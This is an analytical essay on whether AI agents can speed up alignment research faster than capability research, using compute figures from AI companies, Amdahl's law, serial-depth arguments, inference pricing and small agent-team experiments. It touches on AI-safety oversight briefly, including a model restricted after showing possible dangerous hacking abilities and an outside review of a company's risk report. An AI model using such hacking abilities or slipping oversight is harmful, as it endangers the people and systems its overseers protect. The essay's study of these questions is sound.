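OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices it charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. That is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively, over 250 working days. At the same estimate's middle price of $40,000 an hour, $7,000 would pay for only about ten minutes of a single emulation.

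A cheap hour of an agent's time may not produce an hour's worth of research. OpenAI's researchers together used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Anthropic published a similar count in October. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents' total hours passed the staff's in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), explains that these hours measure computation and tool use and don't prove that the work was useful.

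Copies are therefore cheap enough to run by the tens of thousands, but the companies have not published what a unit of good research costs. If an agent's work needs three attempts and a day of an expert's time, most of its cost won't appear in the computing bill.

### Speed as well as numbers

Each agent can also read, write and code faster than a person. The figure from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* suggests that agents are about 8.5 times as fast. This is far below the 1,000x Salamon imagined for emulations, but above the 5x that emulations might reach on present hardware.

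Much of this speed is lost when an agent has to wait for directions. Business Today reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that works 8.5 times as fast as a person, but only a fifth of the time, gets through 1.7 times as much as that person in the same session. The two figures come from different kinds of work, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain why the extra time now comes mostly from running more agents. A person who runs five such agents can work with one while the others wait. More lines of work then move forward at once, though no single one goes any faster.

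If agents needed less direction, they would keep more of their speed. Progress on the first premise would then bring the newer proposal closer to the older one, since the workforce would be both large and fast.

Faster researchers don't speed up the whole field by the same factor, however. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a poll in which Anthropic's research staff estimated that a model called Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much help as it had observed. The post's author disagrees, and guesses that progress would double if each researcher's labour were sped up about five times. He cites another group's model, which implies that the speed-up would need to be about eight times.

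METR's later results are inconclusive. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's measured progress had risen by a factor of 1.9. The productivity estimate covers only the newest model and the progress measurement covers a whole year, so the different dates may explain some of the gap. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. But if both numbers are roughly right, most of the gain to individual researchers does not carry over to the finished model.

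### Whether the labour reaches alignment in time

Leike thought one of the main weaknesses of his plan was that a system much like an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. By the time it contributed much to alignment, companies might already be using AI to automate machine learning research in general. He thought this automation would probably happen anyway, in which case work on an alignment MVP would not make things worse.

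Salamon's objection about emulations applies here too, since a speedup that both kinds of research share does not change which finishes first. Suppose that at human speed alignment needs *A* years and the next dangerous system needs *C* years, and that AI labour speeds them up by factors of *a* and *c*. Alignment finishes first only if

*a* / *c* > *A* / *C*.

In the earlier example, learning to make AI safe took 30 years and building it took 20, so AI labour would have to speed up alignment research more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up capability research. If capability research ran 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's progress, alignment research would have to run more than 2.85 times as fast. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much AI has sped up alignment research.

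A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, presents automation as a reply to people who expect AI to improve too quickly. If AIs can accelerate AI research, they could also accelerate alignment research. This suggests that *a* might keep up with *c*, but the plan may need *a* to be larger than *c*. One participant thinks that pausing capability research for even a few years, once AIs were roughly as able as humans, would improve the situation massively, but considers such a pause unlikely.

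There are reasons to expect *a* to be the smaller factor. According to one reply to Carlsmith's essay, developers can ultimately judge capability research by fairly objective measures, such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. The reply adds that developers can try again after failing to make AI more capable, but may not be able to after a failure of alignment. It concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about work that people cannot judge.

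Companies can still change the balance by deciding what the agents work on. According to Mint, in a sample week in July 2026 Anthropic gave safety about 6% of its AI research computing, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company considers these figures conservative, because it counted computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. If the 30,000 agents were divided in the same proportion as the computing for AI-driven research, 3,600 would have been working on safety, which includes more than alignment, and 26,400 on other things. METR could not confirm how Anthropic divided its computing. According to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached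 any conclusions.

In principle, a company could move thousands of agents to alignment in a day, much faster than it could retrain or hire people. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that spare computing does not automatically go to alignment. OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its new model Astra after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but larger allocations to other models made up about 85% of the loss. OpenAI does not report how much of the added computing went to alignment, and it warns that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

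The time available may also be shorter than the companies' public reports suggest. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

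## Work in which each step needs the one before

A thousand copies at human speed finish a project as quickly as one mind at 1,000 times human speed only if they can divide the work among themselves. Computer scientists worked out how much this matters when they began running programs on many processors at once, and the same arithmetic applies to researchers.

### Total work and the longest chain

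Let *W* be the total work in a project, meaning the years one person would need to do all of it alone. Let *D* be the project's dependency depth, meaning the years that person would need for the longest chain of dependent steps. The chain is part of the project, so *D* is never larger than *W*.

If *N* workers of equal skill each run at speed *s*, they do *N* × *s* researcher-years of work in a calendar year. They therefore need at least *W* / (*N* × *s*) years for the whole project. They also need at least *D* / *s* years for the longest chain, however many of them there are. Both limits apply at once, so

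calendar time ≥ the larger of *W* / (*N* × *s*) and *D* / *s*.

More copies lower only the first term, while more speed lowers both. Once *N* exceeds *W* / *D*, the second term is larger, and adding copies cannot bring the finishing date forward.

The formula gives the minimum time. If no worker stands idle while a step is ready to start, the project takes at most *D* / *s* + (*W* − *D*) / (*N* × *s*) years, which is less than twice that minimum. This assumes that the workers lose no time coordinating and that fast minds never wait for something slow, such as a training run.

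In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl used similar reasoning to defend single fast processors against groups of processors working in parallel. In the formula now known as Amdahl's law, workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and one of them has to do the rest while the others wait. Compared with a single worker, *N* workers then finish the job faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *N*).

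If workers can share 90% of a job, ten finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 finish it 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 finish it 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it ten times as fast. The limit of 1 / *h* on partly automated research comes from the same arithmetic, with people doing the part that the machines cannot.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs, so the part that can't be split among processors becomes a smaller fraction of the whole. Alignment researchers with more copies could likewise test a proposal more thoroughly in the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps. This would improve the result but wouldn't produce it sooner.

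Amdahl's law is also stricter than the minimum based on *D*, because it assumes everyone else is idle while one worker does the unshared part. In a real project, several long chains may run side by side.

### A project of 1,000 person-years

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, gave a simple example of such a project. He imagined that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people working at the same time could finish them in five years. Soares thought a more realistic version was 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years come in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

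Soares was answering researchers who defend work that speeds up powerful AI by arguing that it helps alignment even more. If powerful AI is 26 years away and their work brings it forward by two years, only 24 years are left, one too few to finish the 25-year pieces. Alignment would then not be solved in time, even if the same work also completed all 900 of the other person-years. The example assumes that the four 25-year pieces can be done at the same time, since otherwise 26 years would not have been enough.

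In this project *W* is 1,000, *D* is 25, and *W* / *D* is 40. Forty people could finish it in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and the other 36 doing five short pieces each. A thousand people would also take 25 years, with 816 of them idle at the start and 996 idle after the first five years.

Digital researchers can also change their speed. Each arrangement in the following table supplies 1,000 researcher-years per calendar year, so the project would always take one year if the total amount of work were the only limit. The last column covers a harder version of the project, in which each long piece needs the result of the one before, so *D* is 100.

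| Arrangement | Time for one 25-year piece | Whole project | Whole project if the long pieces follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at 1x | 25 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 200 copies at 5x | 5 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 100 copies at 10x | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 40 copies at 25x | 1 year | 1 year | 4 years |
| 1 mind at 1,000x | 9 days | 1 year | 1 year |

In Soares's version, trading copies for speed brings the finishing date forward until each mind runs at 25x. Beyond that, more speed has no advantage over more copies, because the date depends on the total amount of work. One mind at 1,000x would finish a long piece of work in nine days, but it would then have to do everything else and would finish no earlier than 40 minds at 25x.

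Extra speed stops helping once *s* reaches the yearly supply of researcher-years multiplied by *D* / *W*. With only 100 researcher-years a year, the whole project would take at least ten years, and speed above 2.5x would not shorten it. With 10,000 a year, extra speed would help up to 250x. Speed therefore becomes more important as the number of copies grows.

A deadline of *T* years therefore requires both a speed of at least *D* / *T* and a yearly supply of at least *W* / *T*. To finish Soares's project in two years, researchers would have to run at 12.5x or faster and supply at least 500 researcher-years a year, which 40 researchers at 12.5x could do. No number of researchers at 10x could meet this deadline. At the 5x estimated for emulations on present hardware, the project would take five years. AI agents that kept up a speed of 8.5x would need just under three years, but if waiting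 for human directions cut their speed to 1.7x, they would need nearly 15.

Soares invented these figures to make an argument, and he writes that his real picture of the field is more complicated. He thinks 25 years is optimistic for the kind of theory he has in mind. The results in the table depend completely on *D*, which nobody has measured for alignment research. If the total were still 1,000 person-years but the longest chain were one year, 1,000 copies at human speed would do as well as any other arrangement.

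### Problems that extra processors cannot shorten

Computer science offers some reason to think that long chains are common. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku puzzles to illustrate the idea. A solver can fill in many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to work through them in order. Many easy puzzles may take as much total calculation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

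Liu and colleagues formally define parallel and serial problems using families of yes-or-no questions that can be of any size. A problem is parallel if a network of simple logic gates can answer it with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, and the depth, the longest path through the gates, growing no faster than some fixed power of the size's logarithm. Any other problem is inherently serial. For a question one million symbols long, the logarithm in base 2 is about 20. If the depth grew with the square of the logarithm, a parallel method would need roughly 400 successive steps, while working through the question one symbol at a time would take a million.

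No one has proved that even one problem ordinary computers can solve efficiently is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume that some are, as most computer scientists believe, and say that their distinction would not hold if this is false. If the assumption is true, earlier proofs identify many examples. One is predicting a cell many rows later in Rule 110, a system in which each cell in a row is on or off and eight simple rules determine the next row. An efficient parallel method for this would yield an efficient parallel method for every problem that ordinary computers can solve efficiently.

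The paper adds two proofs of its own. The first shows that even approximately optimal choices require serial calculation in certain artificial decision problems. The second shows that diffusion models, which many image generators use, cannot solve inherently serial problems if their underlying network has a fixed depth, however many times they refine the output.

The hypothesis goes beyond these proofs. It holds that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning and decision making, will require more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues support this partly with other people's experiments. On four mathematics benchmarks, models that used longer chains of reasoning did better than models that used the same number of tokens to produce several answers and take a majority vote. In a simulated movement task, a network with eight layers did better than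 one with four layers that were each 16 times as wide.

The mathematics experiment resembles the choice between a fast mind and many copies. Its results favour long chains, but voting is a poor way to use copies, because they never read each other's work. Copies that divided up the problem and shared partial results might do better. The problems also have known answers that one person can reach in a few hours at most, so the results are weak evidence about how much of a 20-year research programme has to be done in order.

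The theory is also hard to apply to research. Its definition concerns how the required depth grows across a family of questions in the worst case, but alignment research is a single project of unknown size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even if the general problem is serial, a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. They also focus on problems that take a manageable total amount of calculation to solve. For harder problems, they write, the main obstacle may be the exponential amount of work rather than the order in which it must be done. Some research may be more like this, because it requires searching through a huge number of possible ideas, and a thousand copies could try a thousand of them at once.

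The steps in a computation are also very short. Liu and colleagues describe a language model with 96 layers. It can read a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 successive steps because it processes all the tokens together, but it needs about 3.1 million steps to write a text of that length one token at a time. Extra copies cannot speed up the writing of this one text, but at 100 tokens a second it takes about five and a half minutes. Whether an alignment problem needs thousands of such texts in succession depends on the problem, and complexity theory does not settle it.

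### How copies can shorten a chain

Soares's example treats the 25-year pieces as fixed, but the length of a project's longest chain depends partly on how people do the work. A researcher who took 25 years to solve a problem may have spent most of that time on approaches that failed. If a five-year step consisted of ten independent six-month attempts, and only the last one worked, ten copies could have made all ten attempts at once, in six months. Five such steps would then take two and a half years instead of 25. The copies would do no more total work than the lone researcher did, though they would do more than a lucky researcher who found the right approach sooner.

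Making many attempts at once works when no attempt depends on what was learned from an earlier failure. If each failure helps show what to try next, each attempt builds on the one before, and ten copies that start at once will probably repeat the same early mistakes.

Copies can also start a step before the previous one is finished, by guessing its result. Suppose a 25-year piece of work consists of five steps of five years each, and researchers can list the plausible results of each step in advance. One copy works on the first step while others begin the second, each assuming a different result. When the first step is done, the researchers keep the version that assumed the right result and discard the others. With *k* plausible results per step, guessing one step ahead takes 1 + *k* copies, guessing two steps ahead takes 1 + *k* + *k*², and so on.

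| Steps guessed ahead | Time for the 25-year piece | Copies needed, 3 plausible results per step | Copies needed, 10 plausible results per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 1 | 1 |
| One | 15 years | 4 | 11 |
| Two | 10 years | 13 | 111 |
| Four | 5 years | 121 | 11,111 |

With three plausible results per step, 484 copies could complete all four of Soares's long pieces in five years at human speed. Another 180 could do the short pieces in the same time, so 664 copies would finish all the work in five years. Without guessing, even 1,000 copies would need at least 25 years. The researchers would throw away 116 of the 121 lines of work on each long piece. With ten plausible results per step, the long pieces alone would need more than 44,000 copies, which is more than the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Guessing one step ahead therefore takes few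 extra copies, but guessing every step of a long chain at once soon takes too many. Liu and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially in the same way when computers guess a whole sequence of events and then check it in parallel.

A cheaper method is to follow only the most likely result at each step. If each guess is right with probability *q*, and *m* copies work on *m* successive steps at once, then the average number of steps they complete in the time of one is

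(1 − *q*^*m*) / (1 − *q*).

When guesses are right 80% of the time, five copies complete an average of about 3.4 steps in the time one step takes, and adding more copies can't raise the average above five steps. The limit falls to two steps when guesses are right half the time.

Engineers already use this method to make language models write faster. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) describes how a small model quickly drafts the next several tokens and a large model checks the whole draft in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the small model starts again from there. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80% of the tokens, the method roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's language models, at about the same cost per token.

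The method suits text because the small model predicts well and the large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one. Researchers rarely have either advantage. Checking whether a theoretical result is correct may take as long as deriving it. And if the first step of a project is to find a new concept, nobody can list the plausible results in advance, because listing the right concept would require having already found it. Soares expects theoretical alignment work to be largely of this kind.

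Researchers can sometimes avoid a chain of dependent steps by solving a different problem. Recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, read text one word at a time because how they processed each word depended on their internal state after the previous one. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, removed this dependence and can process a whole text at once. But it cannot solve an inherently serial problem in a single pass, so when a question needs many successive steps, it has to write out its reasoning token by token.

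Asking for less can also shorten the work. Liu and colleagues give the example of checking whether a number is prime, which can be done efficiently, although nobody knows an efficient way to find a number's factors on an ordinary computer. Alignment researchers might similarly establish that one particular system is safe enough for one particular use without a general theory of how AI systems acquire goals. But the weaker the evidence for safety, the more likely it is that a mistake will go unnoticed until deployment. Finding a shortcut may also take long thought.

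### The price of speed and the price of copies

A workforce with the ideal mix of speed and copies may still be unaffordable. A few fast emulations cost less than many slow ones, because they need about as much computing power but less memory, though the saving is negligible on Hanson's figures, as AI Impacts reports them. His middle estimate is that memory costs as much as computing only when an emulation runs about ten billion times slower than a person. At human speed or above, memory would add little to the cost, and 40 emulations at 25x would cost about as much as 1,000 at 1x.

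The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points to a much larger saving, because most of the chips in its estimate are needed for memory. If an emulation at 1x needed nearly as many chips as one at 5x, a researcher-year at 1x would cost almost five times as much. Hanson's estimate probably differs so much in part because a very slow emulation could use cheap storage, while a fast one needs expensive memory close to its processors. At the essay's middle price of $70 million per subjective year, Soares's 1,000 person-years would cost about $70 billion. Emulations running at 5x would finish the work in five years, and only four of them would have to keep running after the first year.

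Language models are different because copies can share memory. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. It can fetch them once and use them for many streams of text if all the streams come from the same model. In the simplest case Erdil analyses, with one chip and short texts, a standard H100 could serve about 300 streams at once before calculation took longer than fetching. Up to that point, extra copies would not slow the others down. Emulations could not share memory so easily, because each one's synapses would change with its own experience.

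A single stream runs faster if it is given more chips or if fewer other streams are processed alongside it. More chips can divide the calculation, but they have to exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer as chips are added. A given model on given hardware therefore has a top speed, however much a customer pays. By Erdil's simplified formula, Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, would write about 155 tokens a second on 8 H100s and 234 on 26. On 100 it would write only about 160, because the chips would spend most of their time exchanging results.

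The cost of each token usually rises well before a model reaches its top speed. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, report that in one configuration a chip produced about 5,900 tokens a second across all its users when each user received about 25, but only about 200 when each user received 260. A piece of reasoning that cost $1 at the slower speed would therefore cost about $30 at the faster one and take a tenth of the time. They compare the slow service to a bus, whose many passengers share its cost, and the fast one to a race car.

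AI companies now sell part of this range. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, customers can pay more to get up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same model. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) explains that fast modes need no special hardware, because the provider can put fewer requests on each chip.

The price of speed has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced the mode in February 2026, a 2.5x speedup cost six times the usual price (Willison 2026, *Claude*). For Claude Opus 5, released in July, the same speedup costs twice the standard price, at $50 per million output tokens. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi 2026) gives the standard price as $25, and half that for batches of requests that can wait.

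Better software may reduce the premium further. Shan and colleagues tested TileRT, a program that serves one request at a time on eight chips. It generated 340 tokens a second for its one user, while a conventional system generated 154 for each of its users. TileRT processed about a third fewer tokens per chip. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different chips and number formats, but the loss is small for more than double the speed.

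The following example applies these prices to Soares's project. It assumes that AI agents at standard speed work as fast as people, that nothing else delays them, and that a researcher-year at the standard price costs one unit. Idle copies cost nothing because the developer can switch them off.

| What runs faster | Cost | Finishing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 units | 25 years |
| Everything, at 2.5x for twice the price | 2,000 units | 10 years |
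| Only the long pieces, at 2.5x for twice the price | 1,100 units | 10 years |
| Only the long pieces, at 10x for 30 times the price | 3,900 units | 5 years |

Paying for fast mode only on the long pieces adds 10% to the bill and finishes the project on the same date as paying for it on everything, which doubles the bill. If the developer buys more copies instead, the project still takes 25 years. In the last row, the long pieces take only two and a half years, so the ordinary five-year pieces determine when the project ends, and finishing any sooner would require speeding those up too.

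Developers can already divide their computing in this way. Shan and colleagues describe providers that send only urgent requests to fast service and can move ordinary chips between fast and cheap work by changing the software. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic recommended standard speed for long runs in which an agent works alone. That makes sense when nobody is waiting for the result, but a delay on a project's longest chain of steps delays the whole project, even if nobody is watching the run.

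A developer can save money by speeding up only the longest chain, but it has to know in advance which work belongs to that chain. In Soares's example, the long pieces are known from the start, but real researchers may not discover which problem was holding up the rest until they have solved it. A developer that cannot tell will either pay the higher price to speed up everything or risk speeding up work that wasn't causing the delay.

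## Diminishing returns to additional copies

In Soares's example, 180 people share 900 person-years of short pieces of work and finish in five years, with no time wasted. Real researchers would waste some, even on pieces that don't depend on one another. Two of them might solve the same problem without knowing it, and everyone would spend time reading other people's work and agreeing on who does what. Researchers with similar training would also tend to have the same ideas. These losses grow with the number of researchers and add to any delay from long chains of dependent steps.

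Trammell attributes these diminishing returns to a difference between goods and ideas. A manufacturer who doubles all the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two descriptions of the same new algorithm are no more useful than one.

AI agents duplicate work even when they share their notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents rewrote libexpat, a software library for reading XML files, in assembly language. Within 13 minutes, two agents had each built the same two features. When they built the first, neither could yet see the other's attempt. For the second, one agent had claimed the task in the shared notes, but the other would have learned of the claim only by rereading the right note. In both cases, the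 second version did not improve the best score.

### The parallelization exponent

Economists often describe these losses with a single number. If *N* researchers of equal skill each run at speed *s*, then

rate of progress = *s* × *N*^*λ*,

where one researcher at human speed has a rate of 1, and *λ* is the parallelization exponent. An exponent of 1 means that adding people causes no loss, and an exponent of 0 means that extra people contribute nothing.

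With an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers make progress about five times as fast, and 1,000 times as many about 16 times as fast. The last row below uses the number of agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, as if they all worked on one problem.

| Copies at human speed | Rate at exponent 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 15 | 50 |
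| 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 7.9 | 62 | 1,360 | 30,000 |

Arrangements that supply the same number of researcher-years can progress at very different rates. One mind at 1,000x human speed progresses 1,000 times as fast as one mind at human speed. If progress scales with the number of copies raised to the power 0.4, then 50 minds at 20x progress about 96 times as fast, and 1,000 minds at human speed about 16 times as fast. Matching the single fast mind would take more than 30 million copies at human speed.

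The exponent also affects whether a developer should buy more speed or more copies. Anthropic's fast mode runs a piece of work up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Spending the same money on twice as many copies would at most double the rate of progress, and at an exponent of 0.4 would raise it by only a third. Paying 30 times the price for ten times the speed is a worse bargain, but it still beats 30 times as many copies if the exponent is below about 0.68.

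The formula overstates the benefit of speed because it assumes that a mind running twice as fast does everything twice as fast, without waiting for slow experiments.

### Estimates of the exponent

The 0.4 figure comes from a participant in the online discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. The participant called it about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

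Economists, who call this loss "stepping on toes", have published higher estimates of it. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many studies and found an average exponent of about 0.2, which means that doubling the resources for research raises the output of new knowledge by about 15%.

That average is uncertain. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias. The estimates also tended to be higher when economists measured research by the labour that went into it, the measure closest to counting copies, and lower when the sample included only rich countries.

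It is also unclear how well the estimates apply to AI agents. Much of the evidence appears to concern whole countries, where researchers work for rival firms and on unrelated subjects. An organisation that hires many people quickly may have to accept weaker candidates, while all copies of a model are equally capable. Trammell adds that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects these advantages to produce a large one-time gain in how well researchers can work in parallel. But copies of one model are also more alike than any group of people.

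### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland use three imaginary companies to estimate how much faster AI would improve if AI did all the research. NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. SlowCorp has fewer, less talented staff and only a week to work, while AutomatedCorp has AI researchers who match the best humans and think 50 times as fast.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
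|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 subjective years pass in one calendar year. The number of chips varies so that each company has the same total amount of computing over its working time.

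Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved in its week. If taking away this much labour slows progress at least tenfold, they argue, adding a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, unless today's level of labour is special. Researchers who were naturally 50 times slower than people could make the same comparison, with human researchers as the automated workforce. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20x.

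NormalCorp has five times as many staff as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for parallelization losses that grow with the size of the workforce. The numbers roughly imply that the rate of progress scales with the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each increase in staff multiplies the rate of progress by about three.

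Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage therefore comes from speed. By the formula, its extra copies multiply the rate by 3.2 and its extra speed multiplies it by 50, which together make about 160. This doesn't include the higher quality of its researchers. The guess of 20x is much lower, presumably because AutomatedCorp has no more computing power than NormalCorp.

The best objection in the comments is that the comparison makes SlowCorp look too weak. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and can't finish an ordinary training run in a week, because the industry developed its methods for its present mix of people and chips. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps by much less than a factor of ten. In that case, the argument would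 support a smaller speedup for AutomatedCorp.

Others argued that AI companies need more experiments near the scale of their largest models, because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. Extra researchers could not run more of these without more chips. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. Its writer estimated that AutomatedCorp would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress by doing this.

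Another commenter expected 1,000 research groups to produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a 10x speedup more likely than 20x. Such duplication would reduce the value of extra copies but not of faster thinking. According to a different comment, the value of speed is also doubtful, because researchers may gain little from thinking longer about which experiment to run, and mostly learn to choose good experiments from the results of earlier ones.

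Greenblatt and Lifland's 20x is an estimate of the speed of capability research, so it is little evidence of how fast alignment research would go. If they are right, though, alignment research has to keep up with much faster capability research. In the earlier example, where alignment needs 30 years and dangerous AI needs 20, alignment research would have to run more than 30 times as fast as it does now to finish first.

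Their falling exponent is more useful for alignment because it affects the decision to move agents from one kind of research to the other. Suppose a company has 3,600 agents on safety and 26,400 on other work, and moves half of the second group to safety. With an exponent of 0.4, the other work slows by 24% and safety research speeds up by 85%. With no parallelization loss, the other work would slow by half and safety research would run 4.7 times as fast. Diminishing returns therefore mean that the move slows the company's other work less, but also helps alignment less.

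### A ceiling on useful copies

With a fixed exponent, adding researchers always speeds up progress. At an exponent of 0.4, a million copies would make progress about 250 times as fast as one. Trammell thinks this can't be right, because there is a limit to how much research people can usefully do in parallel at any given time. In his report and the paper behind it, he proposes that progress depends on either the available research effort or "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. Parallelization technology is his term for the tools and methods used to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. In his model, once this technology is the scarcer of the two, adding researchers doesn't speed up progress until someone improves it.

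One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, a way of coordinating many AI agents on one project. Better teams raise the limit on how much additional copies can help, but inventing those teams is also research and has its own limit.

Trammell's main concern is whether AI research would keep accelerating once AI did all of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms could give a company more and better AI researchers on the same chips, who would then find still better algorithms. According to Trammell, past growth rates alone cannot settle whether this would happen, and he distinguishes three cases:

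1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling makes no difference and the acceleration happens as in the standard models.
2. If it improves more slowly than the supply of effort, but faster than the technology that the research is improving, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

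He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly. Automation could make their number grow much faster than anyone can learn to organise them.

For alignment researchers with a deadline, how high the ceiling is when automation arrives probably matters more than how much it rises in the long term. A low ceiling on capability research would help them, since the company could then give its surplus agents to alignment without slowing its other work. But alignment research has its own ceiling, which may be lower.

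Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling on useful copies by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could see how many agents it takes before extra ones mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The fixed period matters because research usually slows as the easy improvements run out, and researchers could otherwise mistake that slowdown for a loss from working in parallel.

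His paper also suggests looking at the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If each one works without the others, people could have found them all at the same time. If they work only in combination, people probably had to find them in order.

### Experiments with small teams of agents

A few months before Trammell's proposal, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tried something similar at Meta in *AIRA2*. They gave AI agents 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine learning model for a problem. A central program kept a collection of candidate solutions and gave each free agent one to improve or two to combine. Each agent had its own chip, and the researchers ran every competition three times, for 72 hours each time. The figures below are the average percentage of human competitors that the system would have beaten, with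 a standard error of three to four points.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents got as far in three hours as one agent did in 24, making them about eight times as fast. Using eight agents instead of four added almost nothing after the first few hours. The scoring may explain part of this levelling off, since each further point requires beating stronger competitors.

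The gain from the first four agents is surprising, because dividing a fixed amount of work among four should get it done at most four times as fast. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think several agents explore more widely, while one agent tends to get stuck improving a single line of solutions. But a single fast agent could also explore widely by pursuing several lines in turn.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method periodically splits an agent's work into several branches, each with the same files but a fresh conversation, and continues from the branch with the highest score. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this consistently did better than one unbroken run that used the same total compute. Some of the apparent benefit of extra copies may therefore come from fresh starts, which a fast mind could also make.

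In Meta's experiment, eight agents working independently improved quickly and then levelled off close to the score of a single agent. When the eight agents could build on each other's solutions, they finished about 11 points higher.

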